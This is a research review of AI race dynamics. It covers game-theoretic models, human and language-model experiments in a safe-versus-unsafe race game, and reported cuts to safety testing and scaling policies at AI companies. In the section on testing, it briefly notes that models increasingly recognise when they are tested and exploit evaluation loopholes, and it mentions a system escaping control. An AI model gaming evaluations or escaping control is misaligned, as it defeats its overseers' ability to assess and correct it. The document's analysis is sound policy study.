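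Faster safety research and more patient investors both favour pacing. But even firms that follow the pacing strategy race if capabilities are already far above the safety threshold, because waiting for safety to catch up would mean years of lost growth while existing systems remained dangerous. A developer that thinks safety research is already hopelessly behind could use this as a reason not to slow down.

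The model makes restraint look easier than it is in some ways. It assumes that safety research advances at the same rate whatever the firms do, and that everyone knows how dangerous each level of capability is. It also has only two firms, whereas in Gan's model of three labs, one lab's restraint achieved much less than a common limit. In another way the model is pessimistic, because its firms ignore everyone else's losses. If they cared about those too, they would slow down at lower levels of danger.

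### What if rivals can't see each other?

Pacing works in this model because each firm can see when the other speeds up. In an extension, Fudenberg and Koh let firms keep new AI models internal for a fixed time before release. A firm can then race in secret during that time, and by the time its rival notices, it has a lead that the rival can't close.

How much secrecy pacing can survive depends on the danger. With the same growth and discount rates, and a hazard that is constant above the threshold, their formula gives very different limits:

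| Hazard above the threshold | Longest lag at which pacing can last |
|---|---|
| 9% a year | About 6 years |
| 6% a year | About 10 months |
| 5.2% a year | About 2 months |

A firm that considers the danger very high would gain little from cheating on a slowdown, even if nobody noticed for years. But when slowing down is only slightly better than racing, the slowdown will fail if cheating can stay hidden for even a few months.

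Visibility can also backfire. In their earlier model, *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh assume a firm that stops can never restart, and its rival learns of the stop only after a random delay. Each firm wants the other to stop first, because the one that continues gains ground in the meantime. Each also suspects that the other may be a type that never stops.

In one example, where racing carries a hazard of 100 percent per unit of time, a firm thinks there is about an 8 percent chance that its rival is willing to stop. If news of a stop takes more than about 2.3 units of time on average to reach the rival, both firms can agree to stop on the same date, because waiting for proof would be too dangerous. If it takes between 0.6 and 2.3 units, each firm prefers to wait for proof that the other has stopped, so neither stops. If it takes less than 0.6, one firm can safely stop first and expect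 a willing rival to follow. A modest improvement in monitoring could therefore destroy an agreement that a large improvement would strengthen. If the firms trusted each other more, there would be no middle range in which neither stops.

### Why a worse disaster might deter nobody

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, first circulated in December 2025, reaches a much gloomier conclusion. Two players are close to deploying AGI. The first to deploy pays an investment cost I and wins a prize V if the AGI is safe, which has probability π. If it is unsafe, both players lose D. When the loser gets no share of the prize, the payoffs are:

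- πV − (1 − π)D − I for the player that deploys first
- −(1 − π)D for the other player

The disaster term is the same in both lines, so it cancels, and whether a player goes first depends only on whether πV exceeds I.

Suppose the prize is worth $100 billion, deployment costs $10 billion, and there is a 20 percent chance of a disaster that would cost each player $500 billion. The player that deploys can expect to lose $30 billion, while the one that waits can expect to lose $100 billion, so deploying is $70 billion better. If the disaster cost ten times as much, the expected losses would be $930 billion and $1,000 billion, and deploying would still be $70 billion better.

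With these numbers, each player wants to deploy first once the prize exceeds $12.5 billion, but deployment has a positive expected value only above $137.5 billion. Tan calls the range between these thresholds the "suicide region". A costlier disaster widens it by raising the upper threshold without changing the lower one. The firms in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model fall into a similar trap.

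The result depends on Tan's assumption that the rival will deploy anyway, so waiting does nothing to prevent the disaster. A player that could count on its rival to wait would lose $30 billion by deploying and nothing by waiting, so it would wait too. Tan discusses a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which cooperation is stable for this reason, once the loss from misaligned AGI exceeds the advantage of going first. Tan replies that the players in that model choose before the race begins, whereas the real race is already under way.

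That reply seems too strong. A race can still slow down once it is under way if firms can see and respond to each other's choices, as they can in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Tan's argument is more convincing for the last step, when a single deployment could decide the race before anyone can respond. Tan also expects monitoring to slow a race in its early stages but speed it up near the end, when a player that sees its rival about to win may deploy an unsafe system first.

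Fear of disaster can even speed up the race if each developer thinks it is more careful than its rivals. Suppose a player believes its own AGI has a 20 percent chance of causing the disaster and its rival's a 30 percent chance. Waiting now costs it $150 billion instead of $100 billion, so the advantage of deploying first rises from $70 billion to $120 billion. In this case, a worse disaster makes the player more eager to deploy first. Tan sees this reasoning in how the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have justified taking part in the race.

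One of Tan's remedies is to share the prize. In the example, the suicide region disappears only once the loser's share reaches about 48 percent. A winner has no obvious reason to give up that much afterwards, so the players would need to sign a binding contract while neither knows who will win.

### Close rivals and desperate ones

Even if firms can see each other, what they learn may not make them more cautious. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to the race model of Armstrong and colleagues. The state with the highest capability minus safety no longer always wins, and its chance of winning depends on how decisive a small lead is. A lead of 0.1 gives a 55 percent chance of winning at a decisiveness of 2, and a 65 percent chance at 6. Dropping all precautions is equivalent to a lead of 1.

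When states learn each other's capabilities, they compete less if they are far apart but cut safety to get ahead if they are close. In the main illustration, open knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than secrecy if decisiveness (how much a small lead matters) is above about 6, and safer if it is below. When small leads matter less, close rivals have less reason to take risks, so the benefit of discouraging distant rivals from competing outweighs the added danger between close ones.

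Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the value of secrecy with South Africa, which built six nuclear weapons between 1979 and 1990 without setting off a race, because its rivals did not know how advanced its programme was. But this is one case, picked to fit the model, and secrecy also prevented anyone from checking how safe the programme was.

A rival that is behind can be more dangerous than one that is level. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), models two states that can deploy a risky technology now or wait until they understand it better. A state that is far behind, or that doesn't greatly mind losing, waits. But a capable state that is behind and badly wants to beat its enemy will risk deploying an immature version, because cutting corners is its only chance of winning. If it catches up, it can be more careful, and the risk falls.

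Holding a rival back may persuade it to give up if it is weak, but may make it reckless if it is strong and hostile. *The IAEA Solution* models an alternative in which the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The deal needs no outside enforcement if both sides gain more by keeping it than by breaking it.

Making the technology safer can also raise the total risk of disaster. In one of Stafford and colleagues' low-hostility examples, if each attempt to deploy the most powerful version has more than about a 20 percent chance of causing a disaster, both states hold back at least until one of them has mastered the technology. If safety research lowers that chance to just under 17 percent, both always deploy it, and the total risk rises. Further improvements then reduce the risk again. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, by contrast,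 faster safety research favours restraint, because it lets firms that pace themselves grow faster without taking risks. Safety research thus encourages caution if it benefits firms that wait, but may discourage caution if it mainly makes rushing less dangerous.

### Five conditions for cooperation

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, written while all three worked at OpenAI, list what makes companies more likely to cooperate on safety:

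- each company is confident that the others will cooperate
- all of them gain a lot if everyone cooperates
- a company loses little if it cooperates and the others don't
- a company gains little by exploiting the others' cooperation
- all of them lose a lot if nobody cooperates

These conditions can partly substitute for one another. Let p be the chance that a rival will be careful. A developer does better by being careful if p × (its payoff when both are careful) + (1 − p) × (its payoff when only the rival rushes) is greater than p × (its payoff when only it rushes) + (1 − p) × (its payoff when both rush).

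In the first section's example, two careful firms got $50 billion each, two that rushed got $10 billion each, and one that rushed alone got $60 billion and left its rival with nothing. Even complete trust would not make a firm careful there. But suppose customers punished unsafe products, so that rushing alone brought in only $45 billion. A firm would then be careful if it saw at least a two-thirds chance that its rival would be too. If the careful firm also kept $5 billion when its rival rushed, a 50 percent chance would be enough. Changing the payoffs can therefore reduce the trust companies need, which is useful when they have little of it.

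In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that shared its values and came close to building AGI first. A careful rival that believed the promise would have less to fear from losing. But OpenAI would decide for itself which projects qualified.

Repeated dealings also help, because a company that breaks its word can expect others to retaliate later. Askell and colleagues warn that very rapid progress would weaken this threat, since the contest might be over before anyone could retaliate. Their best example of self-regulation is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which American nuclear operators inspect one another. Experts generally consider it more successful than the chemical industry's comparable programme. One likely reason is that the institute has outside support from a government regulator, which monitors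 its work and can impose penalties.

### Which conditions can outsiders check?

Developers say they believe in the danger. Fudenberg and Koh report that at the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis answered "I think so" when asked whether he would support a pause if every competitor joined, and Dario Amodei said he would prefer one. These statements don't bind either company, but continuing to develop AI doesn't prove that either man was insincere. In the middle range of Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm that fully believes in the danger still races if it expects its rival to.

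Better evidence would come from decisions that set a developer back, such as delaying a finished model over a problem no rival would have noticed. Developers could also publish their own estimates of the yearly risk. In the numerical example, whether pacing is possible depends on whether that risk is 4 or 6 percent. Nobody can currently estimate it that precisely, so two developers could sincerely disagree about whether pacing is possible.

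Human extinction would hit every developer, but a cyberattack carried out with one company's model might either send its customers to competitors or bring in rules that hurt the whole industry. Lawyers and insurers can partly predict who would pay after a limited accident. Even a shared loss does not restrain anyone by itself, as Tan's model shows. A developer must also believe that slowing down would make the disaster less likely, and it won't believe this if it expects a rival to take its place.

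Progress is the easiest of the three to observe, at least in part. Anyone can test a released model within days, but a model that a company uses only internally can stay hidden for months. Fudenberg and Koh suggest embedding outside evaluators in the companies, and name METR, a research organisation that tests frontier models and in May 2026 published a pilot assessment of AI agents used inside companies. Such evaluators could report how capable the internal models are without revealing how the models work. The evaluators would need access to every leading developer, including the Chinese ones, because a single unobserved competitor would give the others a reason to keep racing.

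## How do people and AI models behave in race experiments?

Formal models of AI races describe firms that work out their best move and then make it. Experimenters can put people in a similar position, pay them by the model's rules and watch what they do. The stakes are small, but the experimenters know exactly what each player stands to gain, which nobody knows about an AI company.

### A race with a safe and an unsafe lane

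In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (July 2026), Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han paired strangers online and asked each to run a company in a technology race. In every round, both players choose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moves a company forward one step, and Unsafe moves it one and a half. The two companies also share 4 points in proportion to their speed, and a company that chooses Safe loses 1 point for its precautions. Two Safe companies therefore earn 1 point each, and two Unsafe companies earn 2 each. If they choose differently, the Unsafe one earns 2.4 and the Safe one 0.6.

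The race ends with probability 0.2 after the fifth round and after each later one, so it lasts nine rounds on average. The company that is ahead at the end wins 100 points, worth £2, and tied companies split the prize. But a winner, unlike a loser, may suffer a setback and lose everything it has earned. The probability of a setback is the share of rounds in which the winner chose Unsafe, multiplied by 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

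The table shows a player's expected points under these rules if both players stick to one choice throughout.

| | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe against a Safe rival | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Unsafe against a Safe rival | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| Safe against an Unsafe rival | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Unsafe against an Unsafe rival | 61 | 27 | 7 |

When the maximum risk is 10 percent, choosing Unsafe is good play because it earns more whatever the rival does. Two Unsafe players even earn slightly more than two Safe ones. With the higher maximums, two Unsafe players earn much less than two Safe ones, but a player still has an incentive to choose Unsafe occasionally. A player who chooses it once in nine rounds against a Safe rival wins the whole prize, with only a 10 percent risk of losing it even when the maximum is 90 percent.

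### What the players did

Of the 471 people recruited, 340 finished the experiment and 338 were included in the main analysis. After the first round, participants chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 percent, and 56 percent of the time at either of the two higher maximums.

Domingos and Han preregistered two main predictions before collecting data, and both failed. They expected people to play more safely at 90 percent than at 60, but the two groups differed by only 0.03 standard deviations. They also expected people's taste for risk, measured beforehand with a choice among six coin-flip gambles, to predict who would choose Unsafe, but it did not.

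The researchers added the 10 percent group after seeing the first results. Its members chose Unsafe more often than the other groups did, by about a third of a standard deviation, and the difference was barely statistically significant. But this group also played later, and 69 percent of its members were South African, compared with 23 percent of the 60 percent group. The difference was no longer significant in regressions that adjusted for nationality, age, sex and taste for risk.

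Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns in the data. Such exploratory analysis is useful for finding hypotheses, but some of the patterns will be coincidences.

The strongest pattern was that players copied their rivals. In the most detailed regression, a player who would otherwise choose Unsafe half the time did so about 65 percent of the time if the rival had just chosen it. In the preregistered regression, which gives each pair its own baseline, the effect was less than half as large and narrowly missed statistical significance. The effect is probably real, though, because many experiments with repeated dilemmas have found that people copy their opponent's last move.

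The evidence for the finding in the paper's title is weaker. After a round in which both players chose Safe, a player who would otherwise have had a 50 percent chance of choosing Unsafe had about a 57 percent chance when one step behind. The p-value was 0.048, just under the usual cutoff of 0.05, and it rose to 0.113 when the regression left out players' first-round choices. By contrast, among players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, those further ahead were estimated to be slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again.

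The rules also give a player who is behind a reason to choose Unsafe that has little to do with fear. Unsafe earns 1.4 points more per round than Safe whatever the rival does, and a player who loses the race never incurs a penalty for the risk. In reality, an AI developer that is behind could cause a disaster without ever taking the lead, and would suffer from it too.

Every participant had a rival, so the experiment can't show how much of the unsafe play came from competition. A comparison group playing alone toward a fixed target, with the same payoffs and risks, would help answer that.

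### Do laggards give up?

Economists had run laboratory experiments on races for decades before anyone framed one around AI. They mostly wanted to test the prediction from patent-race theory that a follower who is far enough behind will quit, which lets the leader reduce its effort.

Early results did not fit the theory well. *Racing with uncertainty* (Zizzo, 2002) tested a race in which luck affects progress and found that leaders did not invest more than followers unless the followers were far behind. The race also did not come to resemble a monopoly as the gap widened. But *Understanding perpetual R&D races* (Breitmoser, Tan and Zizzo, 2010) tested races with a series of prizes and no fixed end, and in most of these one player took a lasting lead.

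*Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity* (Kassab and Xie, 2025) removed luck from the race. Two players race to reach 16 points of knowledge and win a prize, and in each round they buy 0, 1 or 2 points. If both invest, each learns one extra point from the other. In theory, a player who is two or more points behind should stop investing immediately.

In 470 races among 94 people, those who started ahead won about 95 percent of the time. Players who were tied invested the most, about 1.7 points per round, while leaders invested 1.5 and followers 0.9. Many followers kept investing in a race they were almost sure to lose, but they learned to invest less with practice. In sessions that began with short races, their average investment fell from 0.97 points in the first half to 0.59 in the second.

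Aghion, Bechtold and colleagues (2014) ran the clearest test of how competition affects investment, in *The Causal Effects of Competition on Innovation*. They randomly assigned students in Zurich to start level with a rival or one step behind. In the mild version of the game, level rivals split a monopoly profit, and in the fierce version they earned nothing until one pulled ahead. Fierce competition raised level rivals' investment by 35 percent in games likely to be long and 28 percent in games likely to be short. It cut laggards' investment by 20 percent in the long games and 42 percent in the short ones.

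These results match the two effects in the theory of competition and innovation, but the inverted U did not appear. In a separate experiment with 50 rounds, the leading player reached an average technology level of 11.7 with no competition, 12.2 with some and 13.5 with the most.

How hard laggards try also depends on how prizes are awarded. Klein and Schmutzler (2021), in *Incentives and Motivation in Dynamic Contests*, found that laggards tried harder than comparable leaders when each round had its own small prize, but were intimidated by falling behind when one large prize depended on the whole contest. A developer that has lost a few months of subscription sales is in roughly the first situation, while one that expects the first company to automate AI research to win everything is in the second.

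Laggards in patent-race experiments must pay for extra effort, so they save money by giving up. In Domingos and Han's game, however, laggards earn more by going faster. A trailing AI developer could give up or speed up. If it is short of chips, it may quit, as Inflection largely did. If it can catch up by skipping tests, quitting looks less attractive, which fits Stafford and colleagues' prediction that capable laggards will take more risks.

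### Seven language models in the same race

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues, August 2026), which Domingos and Han co-wrote, tested seven language models in the same game, with each model playing against a copy of itself. The models were Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5, three versions of Gemini and two of OpenAI's small "nano" models, so most were cheaper than their makers' best.

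Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time. The models ranged from 17 percent for GPT-5-nano to 83 percent for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, with Sonnet 5 at 22 percent and Opus 5 at 33 percent. The next table shows the percentage of Unsafe choices by maximum risk for people and five of the models. The human figures leave out the first round, and each model figure comes from only ten races.

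| | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 64 | 56 | 56 |
| GPT-5-nano | 12 | 15 | 15 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58 | 50 | 57 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100 | 72 | 54 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100 | 80 | 70 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84 | 71 | 63 |

Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was low and almost never when it was high, which is close to the strategy that maximizes payoffs. GPT-5-nano was cautious even when the maximum risk was 10 percent, where caution reduces earnings. GPT-5.4-nano's average was close to the human average, but it hardly responded to its opponent's last move, which was the best predictor of people's choices.

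People's play also varied far more than most models' play did across runs. Pham and colleagues sorted the first five rounds of play into 11 common patterns. Human players used all 11, while Opus 5 used only two across all its runs. This could matter if companies ever let AI systems make such decisions, because many copies of one model might all make the same mistake.

Describing the company's executive in the prompt as very willing to take risks, instead of very unwilling, raised the rate of Unsafe choices by between 50 and 98 percentage points, depending on the model. A model's rate of Unsafe choices in this game is therefore a poor guide to how it would act under a company's own instructions.

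The races with three, four and five companies used only the two nano models. As the number of companies rose, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16, 27 and 22 percent of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano did so 84, 87 and 84 percent of the time. Neither pattern is strong evidence about the effect of crowding, because the payoffs also change with the number of companies. The companies share 4 points per round however many there are, so after the deduction for precautions, three Safe companies each gain a third of a point, while five each lose 0.2.

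It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested an older, much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time, but worked out the current state of the race only 37 percent of the time and expected payoffs 17 percent of the time. Its Unsafe rate varied from 0 to about 33 percent when the same game was presented through different stories. The seven newer models probably track the game better, but they did not take the same test.

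### Role-playing the whole contest

Players in these experiments can only choose a speed or an investment, but players of the tabletop game Intelligence Rising can negotiate, steal secrets and use force. Teams play the governments of the United States and China and companies such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu, all trying to develop AI that would transform the world. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes what recurred in 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024.

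In the games, companies usually ended up racing, and often stressed safety to governments while giving it low priority internally. They tended to side with their home governments. Theft of model weights or secret methods was among the most common events. Several teams often reached the most advanced AI at about the same time, so there was no single winner. Teams usually cooperated only after a government partnered with companies or nationalised them, and deception was common even after teams had agreed to slow down. The games that ended well almost always involved coordination between rivals.

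This is much weaker evidence than a controlled experiment. The designers set out to simulate a race and to raise awareness of catastrophic risks, so it isn't surprising that players raced and that races went badly. They had no version without a race for comparison. The findings are what the three lead facilitators, who also co-wrote the paper, remembered in a structured interview, and they are reported with words like "often" and "usually" instead of counts. The players were also acting, and even Americans found it hard to switch from playing a president of one party to playing one of the other.

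The game is more useful for finding moves that formal models leave out. For example, neither Gan's labs nor Domingos and Han's players can steal a rival's model, and a developer that fears theft may see less point in investing in a lead. A researcher could test this by allowing theft in only some races.

### From players to companies

Domingos and Han's participants decided alone, within two minutes per round, for a bonus of at most £5. A frontier developer has specialists, months to think and far more to lose. Kassab and Xie's followers moved closer to the theory with practice, which suggests that companies would follow their incentives more closely than beginners do. The high rate of Unsafe play at 90 percent risk may therefore be partly due to inexperience, though companies cannot practise the final stage of an AI race.

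Boards and investors could make a developer more cautious or less. A board can overrule a reckless chief executive or replace a cautious one. An investor with shares in several developers can survive the failure of any one of them, and may accept risks that that developer's managers would not. No player in these experiments answered to an owner, so the results can't show which effect is stronger.

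If a regulator in Domingos and Han's game fined players 1.4 points for each Unsafe round, the fine would cancel what a player gains in that round by choosing Unsafe. The player would still move the extra half step, which can decide who gets 100 points. Fines that offset only the day-to-day savings from skipping precautions might therefore have little effect on a company that expects a large prize for finishing first.

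Copying a rival's recklessness would also work differently between companies, because the players saw each other's choices after every round, while a developer usually sees a competitor's release date but not the tests it skipped. A developer might therefore cut its own testing because of a false rumour that a rival had done the same.

Players in race experiments spend the most when they are level with their rivals, and this is the laboratory result most likely to hold for frontier developers. Kassab and Xie found it, and an earlier draft of Breitmoser and colleagues' paper, *Understanding Perpetual R&D Races* (2008), reports it too, under quite different rules. The leading developers are close to level, so the evidence suggests they will keep investing heavily. But neither experiment gave players a way to be careless, so the result applies only to spending.

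## Have AI companies cut safety work under competitive pressure?

AI companies disclose some of their decisions about safety work through policy documents and launch dates, and journalists uncover some of the rest. It is usually easier to establish that a company shortened a test or weakened a promise than why it did so. The best evidence that competition was the reason is a company's own admission, since few companies want to make one. Accounts from unnamed employees are weaker evidence, and suspicious timing proves little by itself.

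### Less time for testing

Google hurried to release Bard, its answer to ChatGPT. Bloomberg reported in April 2023 that a senior manager had overruled a risk assessment that found the chatbot was not ready, and that one employee had called it a "pathological liar" before its launch. Competition explains the hurry, since Google probably would not have released a chatbot that spring without ChatGPT. The claim that the hurry led Google to override its reviewers is based on accounts from unnamed employees.

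OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, a day before Google's annual developer conference. The *Washington Post* reported that OpenAI had squeezed the safety tests into about a week, and the *Wall Street Journal* reported that executives wanted to draw attention away from Google. OpenAI denied cutting corners but conceded that the launch had been stressful for its staff. The launch date is consistent with the reported motive, but no published document confirms it.

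The best-known report came from the *Financial Times* in April 2025. According to Semafor's summary, *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025), OpenAI had cut the time it allowed for safety tests from months to days. According to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*, testers had six months with GPT-4 but sometimes less than a week with newer models, and one called the change "reckless". People familiar with the matter blamed pressure from competitors such as Google, Meta and xAI.

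Automation may also explain the shorter tests. OpenAI's current approach combines automated tests with in-depth reviews, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. Software can finish in hours what took human testers weeks, and a model that differs little from its predecessor needs less testing. But Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told the *Financial Times* that the company had also fallen short on a promise to train special versions of its models to see how badly people could misuse them, which automation wouldn't explain. Competition is therefore a plausible explanation for the shorter tests, but not the only one.

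The cuts also came as testing was getting harder. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often recognise when they are being tested and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a developer could miss a dangerous capability before release.

A later dispute concerns GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI released within minutes of a rival model from Anthropic in February 2026. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had left out safeguards its own rules required for a model with such strong hacking skills. OpenAI replied that the requirement covered only models that could also act independently for long periods. The timing suggests that both companies were watching each other, but the dispute is about how to interpret OpenAI's rules, and there is no public evidence that competition affected the safeguards.

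The clearest reported cut in safety resources happened earlier, at OpenAI. In July 2023 the company promised 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team that would work out how to control AI systems smarter than people. *Fortune* reported in May 2024 that the team had never received anything close to that. OpenAI dissolved the team that month, and Jan Leike, one of its two leaders, resigned, writing that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Rivalry may have led OpenAI to prioritize those products, but ChatGPT's sudden popularity would have created a shortage of chips even without rivals, and the company was still divided after its board's failed attempt to remove Sam Altman.

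### Reports that came late

Developers usually describe their safety tests in a document called a system card or model card. In 2023 several of them promised the White House they would publish such reports for all significant new models. Between February and July 2025, three companies released models without one.

| Model | Release | Safety report |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's deep research | 2 February 2025 | About three weeks later |
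| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | About three weeks later |
| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | No separate report |
| xAI's Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | About six weeks later |

Google said its first release of Gemini 2.5 Pro was experimental, and OpenAI said GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. Neither company mentioned competition, so its role here is only a guess, although a company in less of a hurry could have delayed its release by three weeks. A late report also doesn't prove that the tests were late, because a company may finish its tests without publishing the results.

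Safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticized Grok 4 before xAI published its model card. Competitors can therefore also pressure each other to be more careful, although xAI may have been planning to publish the card anyway.

### When a rival drops its safeguards

Most leading developers have written rules about which capabilities require which precautions. Twelve companies published or updated such frameworks in 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues, but most of what companies do to manage risk remains voluntary.

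OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025, within days of the *Financial Times* story. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that if another developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI would first have to do four things:

- confirm rigorously that the risk has changed
- acknowledge the adjustment publicly
- judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
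- keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's

The framework is still in force, and OpenAI calls it the foundation of its approach in a later document on complying with Californian and European law. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that, in the same revision, OpenAI stopped treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. That change may have had nothing to do with competitors.

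The reasoning behind the clause is that safeguards achieve little once criminals can get the same help elsewhere. Suppose that one unguarded model leads to 100 serious cyberattacks a year, and that each further unguarded model adds only 5, because most attackers already have what they need. A second developer that drops its safeguards can truthfully say that it adds only 5 attacks. But if five more developers follow the first for this reason, there will be 125 attacks a year, and each of the five could prevent only 5 by restoring its own safeguards.

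This reasoning doesn't apply to the risk that a developer loses control of its own AI. If a careless rival has a 2 percent chance of building a system that escapes, a second developer with the same chance adds to the total risk. A clause limited to misuse would therefore be easier to defend than one that covers every severe risk.

The fourth condition requires OpenAI to remain more protective than the rival, but it would still allow a large drop. If the rival's safeguards stop 20 percent of attempted misuse, OpenAI could go from stopping 90 percent to stopping 30 percent and still comply. The third condition should rule that out, but OpenAI itself decides whether its adjustment meets it. However, the clause reduces the disadvantage of being careful when others are not, which is one of the conditions for cooperation that Askell and colleagues list. A developer that could never respond to a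 reckless competitor might refuse to adopt strict rules.

Google DeepMind made a similar reservation in February 2025. It described some of its precautions as recommendations for the whole industry and said that its own adoption might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. On the same day, Google dropped a 2018 pledge not to build AI for weapons, citing a global competition for leadership in AI, by which it meant competition between countries as well as companies.

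### How Anthropic rewrote its promise

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. As late as May 2025, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. This meant Anthropic would pause if a model became too capable for the safeguards in place.

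Version 2.2 also narrowed one of those precautions by no longer requiring Anthropic to protect certain models from theft by sophisticated insiders. Eight days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model under that security standard. Anthropic said that few employees could steal a model, so the change hardly affected the risk. The timing suggests that the company may have been unable to meet the original standard by the launch date. No public evidence shows whether a competitor influenced that date.

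On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced its entire Responsible Scaling Policy. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old policy listed required safeguards for each level of capability and committed Anthropic to pause if they were not in place. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. In the current version, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic says of the industry-wide measures that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research.

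Anthropic has acknowledged that competition was part of the cause this time. It told Business Insider that the change reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation (reported in Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*). An executive told *Time* that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead" (reported in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*). The company also gave as reasons that it had found fixed lists of safeguards too rigid and couldn't say in advance which tests would show that a model had become dangerous. Holden Karnofsky, an Anthropic employee who argued for the change, thinks the specific commitments were a mistake from the start, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*.

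Anthropic retained three promises that depend on its competitors. The first two apply only to "highly capable" models, meaning roughly those that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost or that double the pace of AI progress.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and clearly no competitor is close | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as it has a significant lead |
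| Every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make that argument | To match or exceed their precautions, and to delay until it does |
| A competitor has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

The table leaves out the most likely situation, in which Anthropic is level with several competitors and one of them is careless. Anthropic has not promised to delay in that case and says only that it would "strongly consider" a pause. The first promise would not apply now because the leading developers are close to level, and the second requires strong evidence about every competitor's precautions.

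The threshold may be near. METR, an outside evaluator, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely with the help of AI. That does not meet Anthropic's definition, which covers AI capabilities as a whole and requires signs of even greater acceleration.

Critics disagree with Anthropic about how much it had promised before. Mowshowitz treats the new policy as a breach of trust. One commenter on the LessWrong discussion *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalls that Anthropic employees never described the old policy as depending on what other companies did. But from October 2024, a footnote in the old policy allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. The policy's opening pages did not mention this exception.

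The new policy also requires Anthropic to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months. If Anthropic justifies going ahead partly because rivals' models are dangerous anyway, it must compare its safeguards with theirs. If that argument plays a major role, Anthropic's board and the trust that elects most of the board must approve the report. The company gave up a promise to stop and took on reporting duties, which is different from cutting its safety staff or budget.

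### Delays and lost revenue

Developers have also held models back even when doing so put them at a disadvantage. In July 2025 OpenAI postponed its open-weight models, saying it needed more time for safety tests, and released them in August. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models that year after tests could not rule out that the models would help beginners make biological weapons.

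*I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei has listed nine decisions that put safety or principle ahead of business. They include Anthropic's decisions to keep its Mythos model off the market for four months and to turn away Chinese-controlled companies. An executive told the *Financial Times* in 2025 that turning away those companies would cost revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Neither decision was purely a sacrifice, because refusing Chinese customers also makes it harder for Chinese competitors to copy Claude, and a company that withholds a model can still use it for its own research.

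A stronger example came on 30 November 2026, when Anthropic said it had postponed the first stage of training for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Amodei said no particular incident prompted the decision. Six weeks is nearly half of the 93 days by which the best open-weight model trailed the leaders in Raschka's comparison. Because the delay affects training, Anthropic can't use the new model internally in the meantime.

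According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, Anthropic was increasing its safety and security staff by moving more than 100 employees from building models, in addition to dozens it had already moved. Amodei wants every developer to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more powerful model to build the next one, but Anthropic will try only 14 days on its own. The shorter wait may be a cautious first trial, or it may roughly indicate how long Anthropic thinks it can wait if its competitors don't.

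Anthropic's shares closed 15.9 percent higher on the day of the announcement, but this is poor evidence that the stock market rewards caution. Investors may have approved of the delay, or at least not minded it, but rumours had also been spreading that weekend that Anthropic had found a way to defeat encryption with AI.

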